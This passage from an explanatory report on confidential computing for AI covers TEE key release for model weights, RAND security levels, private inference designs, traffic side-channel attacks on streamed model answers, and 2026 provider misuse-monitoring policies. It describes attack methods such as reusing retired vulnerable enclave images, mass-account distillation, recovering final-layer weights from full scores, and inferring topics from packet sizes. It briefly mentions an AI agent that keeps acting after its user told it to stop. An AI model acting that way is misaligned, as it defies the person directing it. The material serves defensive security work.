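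In the third arrangement, a KMS inside the TEE generates the key there and never releases it, so no administrator can copy it. Some kinds of TEE have no persistent storage, so the company may have to keep one running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory. If every machine holding the key stops, the key is lost. Updating the KMS is also awkward because a new version has a different measurement. The old version therefore needs a rule for deciding which successors may receive the key, and whoever controls that rule indirectly controls access to the weights.

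Wherever the KMS runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging each use of it. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline until a machine needs to load the weights. This is practical because the exchange happens only at start-up.

### Retired images that can still obtain the key

A release policy can also become dangerous if nobody updates it. Suppose the company finds that version 1 of its model server has a bug that lets a malformed prompt take over the program. It releases version 2 but leaves the measurement of version 1 in the KMS policy. An attacker who controls the host can start version 1 on genuine hardware and obtain an accurate report. Because the measurement matches the policy, the KMS releases the key, and the attacker uses the old bug to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", and they advise removing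 an image's access to the key as soon as the company retires the image. Old firmware poses the same risk, so the policy should also set minimum firmware versions.

Removing version 1 from the policy stops future key releases to that version, but a data key that has already leaked still decrypts the weights. The company would have to encrypt the weights again under a new key, and even then an attacker who had the leaked key and had kept the old ciphertext could still read it.

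### What a matching hash leaves open

A program can have a matching measurement and still be unsafe, so somebody has to read its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and receives the weights and architecture in encrypted form, so the company can publish the loader's code without revealing the model. If only the company and the cloud provider can see the source, the hospital has to rely on their audit.

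The audited source may still differ from the program that runs. If the company compiles the code, it could add a few lines that copy the records, and an intruder in its build system could do the same without the company's knowledge. An attacker could also alter the build tools. Aumasson's 2016 review of SGX showed that enclave build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have tampered with them.

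Reproducible builds address this gap. In a reproducible build, the same source always yields the same file, bit for bit. The hospital compiles the published source itself, measures the result and compares it with the measurement in the attestation. Developers have to eliminate differences such as timestamps and compiler versions at every stage, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. Where that is impossible, the parties can use tools that compare the compiled program with the source, or rely on an image that a third party has built and checked. A match does not rule out a sabotaged compiler, because such a compiler would insert the same malicious code for everyone who used it.

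The hospital is unlikely to rebuild the program for every update, and a dishonest company could give one customer a special version. A public transparency log makes this harder to hide. The company adds the measurement of each release to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit without detection, and the hospital's software rejects any measurement not on the list. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂(n) hashes, or roughly 20 for a million entries. Changing an old entry would also change the hash at the top of the tree. Independent monitors compare these top hashes to detect an operator that shows different lists to different people.

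A log makes a malicious release visible, but somebody still has to examine it. Auditors can miss mistakes in the operating system, in a machine-learning library such as PyTorch or in the code that handles network traffic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

### RAND's security levels for weights

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on who might try to steal the model. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. At SL5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

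RAND calls for confidential computing from SL4 upwards, "when available", and sets three conditions:

- The TEE must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response.

Common practice falls short of the first two conditions. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. The exchange above fails the second condition because the company generates the data key outside the TEE and the KMS sends it in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require a KMS inside the TEE.

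RAND did not expect TEEs to be enough on their own. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail, and SL5 requires eight. One layer at SL4 is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, such as 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. A thief who had defeated every other protection would still need 20 years to copy the whole file, or less if the weights were compressed. But 1.6 kilobytes is only a few hundred words of text, so the limit would also be too low for a busy commercial service. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether such limits work and what they cost. They agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing is valuable, and RAND considered it feasible soon but not yet ready for production.

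For SL5, RAND proposed a sealed device modelled on the hardware security modules that protect the most sensitive cryptographic keys. The weights would stay inside the device, and its hardware would allow inference and limited fine-tuning but could never output them. RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 impossible at the time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later called for a national effort to reach SL5.

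*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) turned the idea into a first draft of detailed requirements. The non-profit task force behind it, which includes security staff from AI labs, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Systems that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each accelerator needs its own identity key and a key store that the host cannot reach, and must block the host from its memory before decrypting anything.

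Current GPUs do not meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell depend on the processor's TEE instead of the GPU itself. They also point out that programs approved one at a time could leak the weights in combination, even if none is malicious. One approved operation might copy weights into a working buffer, and another might export that buffer. Ascend-CC, a research design, addresses this by using the accelerator's firmware to verify the sequence of operations. Such hardware changes take years, so the draft urges labs to involve chip makers early.

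The draft is meant for development and internal use, above all by labs close to automating their own research. A network without outside connections could not serve the hospital. However, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running finished models, using strict partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND now thinks such centres can be built with proven technology, a marked change from 2024, but only if connectivity is limited, software is fixed and physical access is restricted. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but detailed design has not begun.

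Another RAND report extends the five levels from weights to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. These are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, most of which a TEE doesn't protect.

Actual security is well below these targets. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic describes confidential inference as one part of its effort to secure its weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if the weights can be decrypted only inside the system that protects users' prompts, a thief has to break the same protections to get either the weights or the prompts. However, a single serious flaw could then expose both.

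### The Weight Custody Manifest

Until recently, each supplier defined its own conditions for releasing a key. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a model's owner state where and when its weights may be decrypted. The standard is a preview specification, released with a Python toolkit and 91 test cases (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

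The workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The processor's report, and the GPU's if the owner requires one, tie together the challenge, the measurement and a public key for that launch. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that workload can read it. The owner can withdraw access later if conditions change.

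OPAQUE says that the standard protects the model from the customer, whereas existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model. This overstates the difference, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic had described key release for weights more than a year earlier. The standard's more useful contribution is a common, signed format for the owner's conditions, especially for companies that sell models to run on customers' own sites.

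The public demonstration offers little evidence about security. According to Pogorelec, it runs the broker and the workload together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing them shows that the code follows the protocol's logic, but a company would still have to test its own hardware. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. It also says that two independent builds of the toolkit matched across 5,948 files, which is good evidence that the toolkit is reproducible but doesn't show whether the hardware checks work.

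In every system of this kind, an attacker who has extracted the attestation key from a chip can sign false reports that look genuine, and the broker will release the key to the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect key release does not prevent a customer from copying what the model does. In distillation, the customer sends many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. This requires neither obtaining the weights nor breaking any hardware. Sharif, in a proposed internet standard for signing AI outputs, cites a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held over 16 million exchanges with a frontier model. They averaged about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a limit on each account might not have stopped them.

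A customer can also recover some weights exactly if the service returns too much information. The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by a fixed matrix to score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, which usually has many more than h entries. If the service returns all the scores, a customer can collect them for more than h prompts and find that the score vectors span only h dimensions. This reveals the model's width and, up to a change of coordinates, the final matrix, but the deeper layers are harder to recover.

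RAND's countermeasures include limits on queries per account, monitoring for suspicious patterns across accounts, and small random changes to the scores. RAND rates these AI-specific defences as less reliable than most of its other recommendations. They are especially hard to apply when a model runs on a customer's own site, because NVIDIA's design for such sites prevents the model provider from seeing the prompts or answers. The company could build a query limit into the attested program, which the hospital could not alter without changing the measurement and losing access to the key. But the hospital would own the disk and could restore an old copy of the query count after each restart, so the company's key broker would have to keep the count.

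## How a prompt reaches a model that its operator cannot read

Once the weights of the company's diagnostic model are decrypted inside the TEE, a doctor at the hospital can send it a question about a patient. The question must stay encrypted across the internet and the provider's own network until it reaches the TEE. Private inference means running a model on prompts that only attested code can decrypt. It requires encryption that extends further into the provider's systems than an ordinary website's encryption does.

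### Where ordinary encryption ends

Ordinary AI services encrypt the doctor's question in transit with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. TLS protects data only as far as the machine that holds the private key for the provider's certificate. In a large service, this is usually a load balancer, which decrypts each request and passes it to a free server. From that point, the provider's staff and software can read the patient's record. The certificate proves who controls the web address, but not what software runs behind it.

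A private inference service encrypts the prompt twice. The load balancer removes the outer TLS layer, but the inner layer uses a key pair that the TEE generated, and the private key never leaves the TEE, so the load balancer and the software that manages the servers can route a request but cannot read it. Cohere's *Security Model* describes this arrangement for Model Vault Encrypted, the confidential version of the company's hosting service.

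As in key release, the attestation includes a hash of the public key, which ties the key to the TEE. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes the checks at sol pbc, a small company whose journal app can send work to a model in Microsoft's cloud. The app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, the GPU's evidence, and a fresh signed statement of what the machine booted. It also rejects processor firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing, not even the user's credential. If it fell back to an ordinary connection, a hostile host could make a check fail and then read everything the app sent.

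The hospital's software and the TEE can then agree on a secret while the host watches. The TEE has a private number b and publishes B = bG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The hospital's software picks a new random number a for this request and sends A = aG along with the encrypted question. Both sides can now calculate the same point:

aB = bA = abG

The host sees A and B but cannot practically calculate abG from them. Both sides derive encryption keys from this shared point, and the TEE uses one of these keys to encrypt the answer. If the TEE sends the answer a few words at a time, it encrypts each piece separately. OpenGradient's *private inference* describes a service whose enclave also signs a hash of the request, the answer and the time, so a user can later prove where an answer came from.

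However, the host can store the ciphertext, and if b ever leaked, the host could decrypt every question sent to that key. Frequently replacing the key pair limits the damage.

### Hiding who sent the prompt

The provider can still see the internet address each request comes from. An address belonging to a cancer clinic, for example, reveals something about the user even if the provider cannot read the request. Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), an internet standard, can hide the address by placing a relay between the user and the provider. The relay can see the user's address but cannot decrypt the request, which it forwards to the provider without the address. This works only if the relay's operator is independent of the provider and the two do not share records, because together they could match requests by time.

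An ordinary login would undo this protection, since it would tell the provider who was asking. But the provider still needs to know that the user has paid or has not exceeded a limit. Anonymous credentials separate the two. In one version, based on RSA signatures, the provider has a public key (N, e) and a private exponent d. The user's device picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the provider

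H(m) · rᵉ mod N

where H is a hash function. The provider checks the user's account and signs this value by raising it to the power d, which gives H(m)ᵈ · r. The device divides by r and is left with H(m)ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the provider has never seen. The device later spends the token through the relay. The provider can verify the signature and record the token as used, but it can't tell which user it signed the token for. Apple uses blind signatures of this kind, and Google and Meta also separate the account check from the request.

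### Preventing an operator from choosing a victim

An attacker who has broken one server's TEE, perhaps by wiring a device into its memory bus, still has to steer a particular doctor's questions to that server to read them. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, to prevent such steering, and calls this property non-targetability. The load balancer selects a small set of servers without information that identifies the user, and the user's device encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it.

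If the attacker controls m of N servers and the device encrypts each request to k servers picked at random, the chance of exposing a request is roughly km/N. With one compromised server out of 10,000 and three recipients per request, that is 0.03%. Over 1,000 requests, the chance that the attacker can read at least one rises to about 26%, so a frequent user may still be exposed. Random routing does stop the attacker from choosing whom to expose, and reading a large share of the traffic requires compromising a large share of the servers.

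A dishonest operator could also give one user a public key or software version that no one else gets. Transparency logs help expose this. jer and extro instead build the accepted measurements into their open-source app, so sol pbc cannot change them without visibly sending everyone a new release.

Random routing suits services with many users who share servers. Cohere gives each business customer dedicated machines. This keeps other customers' programs away from the hospital's data, but anyone who controls the host knows which machines to attack, so the hospital depends more heavily on the TEE.

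### No administrator login and no stored prompts

A server with a remote login could pass attestation at launch and still let an administrator read prompts later. Apple left remote logins and general-purpose logging out of Private Cloud Compute. Its servers can export only logs and statistics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. The servers delete the user's data after answering and create new storage keys at every restart, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

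If the provider only promises zero data retention in a contract, the hospital has to trust that promise. If the provider runs an attested program that has no means of saving prompts, the hospital can check the program. A provider that never held readable chats would also have none to produce if a court ordered it to. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites a lawsuit in which the New York Times obtained an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

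### Five services compared

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as companies that already run such systems. Their users must still trust the hardware makers, the companies that run the relays and the systems that monitor for abuse, among others.

Users of Private Cloud Compute, which Apple presented in June 2024, place most of that trust in Apple. It designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers, so no independent manufacturer vouches for the hardware. To compensate, Apple is unusually open about the software. It promised to publish the software image of every production release and record each one in a public log, and it gave researchers a version they can run on a Mac. It also released the source code of some security components.

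Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features on phones. It combines TEEs on AMD processors with servers built around Google's own TPU chips, so users rely heavily on Google's account of how it secures those servers. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and concluded that the design limited the exposure of user data unless Google as a whole organisation decided otherwise. A strict threat model would also cover a decision by Google to expose the data. NCC Group also found a timing leak in the relay system that could help identify users under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal.

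Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, but sending them to an ordinary AI server would have let Meta read them. Meta uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so it does not have to vouch for its own chips. An outside company runs the relay, and another third party keeps the log of approved software. Meta said it would publish hashes of its server images and make some components available to researchers. But Meta also writes the WhatsApp app that checks the attestation, and a malicious update could skip the check.

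Cohere, which launched its encrypted vaults in September 2026, lists itself and the cloud provider among the parties that customers do not need to trust. Customers must trust the makers of the processor and GPU, as well as Intel Trust Authority. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, this Intel service confirms that the hardware evidence is authentic and that the encryption key belongs to the TEE. Intel also offers an optional way to verify the service. Outsiders can inspect Cohere's build pipeline, container images and runtime policy, and competent reviewers still need to read the code because Cohere wrote it. Some low-level firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform is closed, so customers can identify its version through attestation but cannot audit it.

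OpenAI's Private Inference is the newest and least documented of the five. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of business customers had begun testing it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted in attested hardware environments, and that OpenAI is adding capacity but has not set a date for general release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the product is in alpha and has no published price. Neither report names the chips or the attestation service, or mentions any published code. OpenAI also has plans beyond business customers, as its job advertisement *software engineer private computing san francisco* mentions private inference features for ChatGPT and future consumer devices.

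| Service | Who must still be trusted | What outsiders can inspect | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple, as maker and operator; the relay companies | Software images, public log, some source code | Not a stated aim; Apple ran the servers itself |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google; AMD; the relay companies | NCC Group's review | Not a stated aim; Google runs the servers itself |
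| Meta Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA; the relay company; the WhatsApp app | Hashes of server images, third-party log, some components | Not a stated aim |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Intel or AMD; NVIDIA; Intel's attestation service; closed platform firmware | Build pipeline, container images and runtime policy | No promise; the security model covers prompts and answers |
| OpenAI Private Inference | OpenAI's hardware suppliers, unnamed in reports of the pilot | "Verifiable" controls, with no details in those reports | Reports mention only customers' data |

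The operators of the four older services all promise to protect the user's data, but none promises to protect the weights. With key release, the same TEE could also hide the weights from a cloud provider, which would matter most to a developer that runs its models in somebody else's data centre. Apple, Google and Meta designed their services for servers they control, so they have less need to hide the weights from an outside operator.

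### What becomes harder

An ordinary service saves a great deal of work through prompt caching. If thousands of requests begin with the same instructions, the server processes those instructions once and reuses the result from its KV cache. A service that deletes everything after each answer cannot do this, and random routing makes a user's next request less likely to reach a server with a useful cache. Sharing a cache between users is also risky, even inside a perfect TEE. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which an attacker sent guesses to a shared server and timed the replies. An unusually fast reply suggested that another user had recently sent the same text. A service can avoid this by reusing cached text only within one customer's requests, but it must then process the same text again for each customer.

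Retrieval, in which the model looks up documents before it answers, raises a similar problem. If the hospital's records are in an ordinary database, the search query reveals the doctor's question to the database's operator. Even if the records are encrypted, the operator can see which ones the model fetched. The hospital could put the database inside the TEE, or search its records on its own computers and attach only the relevant passages to the prompt. Much like the second option, sol pbc's app sends only the text, images or audio that the model has to read and keeps the rest of the journal on the user's device.

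Tool calls can undo the protection. If the model looks up a drug interaction on a public website, the website can read the query. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an academic design for confidential inference, warns that AI agents can accidentally send sensitive data to the cloud because their behaviour is unpredictable. OpenGradient offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through its private endpoint. If those models run on their developers' own servers, OpenGradient's enclave has to pass on the prompt in a form the developer can read. The relay would then hide the user's address but not the prompt.

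Debugging is harder because engineers usually investigate a failure by looking at the request that caused it. If one patient's record crashes the model server, the company may learn only the time and an error code, because an ordinary crash report would include a copy of the server's memory, which contains the record. The engineers then have to reproduce the fault with invented data or ask the hospital to send the record.

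### What message sizes and timing still reveal

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not its length. In the ciphers that TLS normally uses, as McDonald and Bar Or explain,

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Most AI services stream their answers, sending each token (a word or word fragment) as soon as the model produces it. Suppose the model replies "The tumour is benign" and each word is one token. Counting the spaces, the pieces are 3, 7, 3 and 7 characters long. If the last word were "malignant", the last piece would have 10 characters, and an observer who had guessed the rest of the sentence could read the diagnosis from its size.

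Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that such sequences of lengths can be enough to reconstruct text. They trained a language model to guess sentences that fit the lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could detect a single sensitive topic. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on unseen versions of the question. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, where perfect separation scores 100% and random guessing about 50%. The best classifier scored above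 97% for 17 of the models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models.

Real eavesdroppers would face far more unrelated traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results for 10,000 unrelated conversations per target. They projected that, for 17 models, an attacker could find at least 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm. This projection is uncertain because a perfect score means only that the test produced no false alarms among about 2,300 unrelated conversations, too few to predict what would happen in 10,000. For three OpenAI models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tried to find half of the targets, a drop that one false alarm in the test would produce. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading, although they note that more training data and longer conversations would probably help an attacker.

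They tested three defences, and none removed the leak:

| Defence | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Adds fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

All three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Batching worked much better for most of the other models tested. Packet injection kept the answers fast but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

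McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which Cloudflare had already adopted after the work by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the attacks then known no longer posed a practical risk to padded traffic. But *NetEcho* (2025) examined the defences at providers including OpenAI and DeepSeek and found that significant information still leaked. It also introduced an attack designed to recover both prompts and answers.

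Later work expanded what an observer can infer. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. Using packet sizes, directions and timing, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. It identified the type of prompt, such as coding or mathematics, from six options with 76.7% accuracy. When teams of AI agents worked together, it identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and some of the signal remained even when the observer saw only one agent's traffic. The conditions favoured an attacker because the researchers ran the models on their own server, used only 60 different prompts and gave the classifier a fixed list of possible answers. A commercial service with padding and thousands of simultaneous users would be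 harder to analyse.

None of these experiments tested a confidential service, but a TEE does not by itself remove the leak. Cohere lists message timing, message sizes and the identity of the model among the risks that remain. The host is also better placed than an eavesdropper on the internet, because it can see packets as they leave the server, before network delays blur their timing. A relay sees the user's address and the sizes of the encrypted messages, so the company running it could use this kind of analysis to link a person to a topic without decrypting anything.

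A TEE can pad its messages before it encrypts them, so the host never sees their true lengths. The strongest protection is to make every message the same size and send them at a fixed rate, but this uses more bandwidth and slows the answers. Sending the answer only when it is complete also hides the lengths of individual tokens, but the doctor has to wait, and the total length and response time can still reveal something. Zhang and colleagues, cited by McDonald and Bar Or, could infer the target language of a translation from the time the model took to finish.

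## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot read the prompts

Private inference hides a doctor's questions from the company that owns the model, but it would also hide the questions of a criminal who had stolen the doctor's password and wanted help breaking into another hospital's network. AI companies usually look for misuse with classifiers, programs that sort prompts and answers into categories such as "cyberattack" or "harmless", and staff may read some of what the classifiers flag. If only the TEE can decrypt the prompts, neither the staff nor a classifier outside the TEE can read them.

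A provider can check each request as it arrives and then discard it, but this misses misuse that becomes apparent only over time. Suppose the criminal asks on Monday how hospitals lay out their networks, on Tuesday how a flaw in a remote-access program works, and on Friday for a script that finds machines running that program. The hospital's own security staff might ask any of these questions, but when all three come from an account that otherwise asks about X-rays, they look like preparation for an attack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists similar cases, such as people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards or coordinate across accounts. It also includes a case where the user may be innocent, in which an AI agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

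### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic's first solution was to store business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, starting in June 2026, if the customers used its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) identifies these models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained on its help pages that the change affected only organisations with zero data retention, including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its automated systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

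Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives their reasons. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Some rules also restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers would not qualify. Kerner links to a report in The Information that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen restricted their use of models because of fears about data.

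On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), designed to find patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention. Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored records to the customer's side. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that monitoring remained compulsory under the new policy.

Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. For those customers, it gave up the records it had just called necessary for effective detection, and it did not explain how it would detect misuse without those records.

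### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Under zero data retention with PSP, the customer stores its own prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and can share some of them with OpenAI to appeal.

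The records therefore still exist, and "zero" describes only what OpenAI keeps. The hospital must now keep an archive of its doctors' questions, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. He thinks the two companies disagreed about how much raw content a provider needs beyond the signals it keeps, since no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

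Zero data retention has exceptions. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps images flagged as such for manual review. According to its developer documentation, encrypted data from the model's prompt cache can also stay on GPU servers for up to 24 hours. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* recommends that buyers ask whether "zero" covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts.

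More importantly, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice in advance. The customer then gets one of two other settings:

- **Private Retention with PSP**, formerly called Eyes Off, keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's staff do not review it unless the law requires them to.
- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and lets its staff read it. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

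In August OpenAI said it was developing a way to store records itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI does not promise such keys for Private Retention in its developer documentation. The exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI can decrypt those logs or have someone else decrypt them.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS lets the customer keep activity data in its own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys, access policies and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic, but the company has not announced how long the window is. The systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that somebody is using stolen credentials, which would include a criminal using a doctor's password. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate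 them.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and each customer has to turn on the ones it wants. A hospital that chose only customer-owned storage would control where its records were kept, but an Anthropic employee might still read them.

| | OpenAI: zero data retention with PSP | Anthropic: EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
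| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the records | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| What the provider learns from an alert | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| Appeal | The customer may share records with OpenAI | Not described in the announcement |

### What customer-held keys protect

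Neither company mentioned attested hardware when it announced its system. The protections they described depend on storage and keys held by the customer, and on the provider's own policy.

With its own storage and keys, the hospital can see in its audit log when the provider's software reads the archive, and it can cut off access by disabling the key. But a classifier cannot sort ciphertext, so the hospital has to let the provider's software decrypt the records. Anthropic warns that the cloud provider will charge for data that leaves the account, which suggests that the analysis happens outside it. Unless the analysis runs in an attested TEE, the hospital has only a promise about what else happens to its records there.

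Customer-held storage protects only data at rest, so it does not stop the operator of an ordinary server from reading a prompt while the model processes it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim that its system finds patterns without anyone at the company reading the prompts. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. A paper can show that a design makes sense, but the hospital needs attestation or an independent audit to know that the machines in use follow it. OpenAI is testing confidential computing in Private Inference, which 凤凰网 describes as the other half of Private Intelligence, the business offering that includes Private Safety Processing.

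### Whether customers can investigate themselves

A customer that reviews its own alerts has a conflict of interest. Suppose a hospital's research department uses the model to break into a rival's systems, and the alert goes to the hospital's security team. Reporting it could cost the hospital its access to the model and expose it to a lawsuit, so managers might prefer to close the case quietly. The problem is worse if the customer is a shell company set up for the attack, because the attackers would learn from the alert that they had been detected.

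In many cases, though, the customer is the victim. A hospital whose passwords have been stolen wants to stop the thief, and its staff can tell much faster than Anthropic whether a doctor was working at three in the morning. Companies already investigate their own employees for fraud and data theft. Anthropic also accepts that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, so if the law bars its own staff from doing this review, the customer's staff are the obvious substitute.

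OpenAI's design deals better with a dishonest customer, because OpenAI receives the category and severity too and can suspend the account whatever the customer decides. It can also move a suspect customer to Safety Retention. Anthropic may have similar safeguards, but its announcement describes only alerts to the customer. Both companies limit these arrangements to customers they consider eligible, which should keep out some shell companies. Eligibility limits do less against an attacker who spreads the work over stolen accounts at several firms. Each firm's archive would then hold only part of the work, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained how its software would connect the parts.

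### Whether automated review is a form of access

If the provider's software reads every prompt, the provider arguably has access to them all. A program can search a million conversations faster than any employee, and whoever controls the program decides what it searches for. A lawyer who has promised a client confidentiality may not care whether a person or a program found the client's secret if the provider learns of it either way.

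A misuse classifier that runs in the same TEE as the model doesn't expose the prompts anywhere new, because the model already processes them there. A customer such as a hospital should therefore judge the classifier by what leaves the TEE. This holds only if the classifier is inside the attested boundary. If it runs on the provider's ordinary servers, the prompts are exposed there too, and whoever operates it can copy them. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can improve both privacy and safety, because they support strong guardrails without routine human access and give guarantees that outsiders can audit.

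### Running the classifier inside the TEE

The company could build such a system for its diagnostic model from parts that earlier sections describe. It would put the classifier in the same software image as the model server, so the attestation would cover both. The TEE would decrypt the doctor's question, the model would answer, and the classifier would score the exchange before the TEE deleted the text.

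To notice patterns, the TEE has to carry something over from one request to the next. It doesn't have to be the text. In a simple version, the classifier gives each exchange a risk score s between 0 and 1 and keeps one running total R for each account:

R(new) = 0.9 × R(old) + s

The TEE raises an alert when R passes a threshold, say 1. A single exchange that scores 0.3 doesn't trigger an alert, but four in a row bring the total to 1.03 and do. The factor 0.9 makes old exchanges count for less, so occasional odd questions don't add up to an alert. The TEE encrypts R before storing it but, as with a query limit, needs a trusted counter elsewhere to detect a host that restores an older, lower total.

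The hospital cannot investigate from a running total alone, so the TEE also has to send it the flagged exchanges, encrypted to the hospital's own key. The company receives only a category and a severity. With eight categories and four severity levels, there are 32 possible alerts, so each carries at most log₂(32) = 5 bits, compared with thousands of bits in a page of text.

Five bits can still be damaging. The label "biological weapons, severe" next to a hospital's name is a serious accusation, and the company may be unable to check whether it is true.

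### Alerts that the provider cannot check

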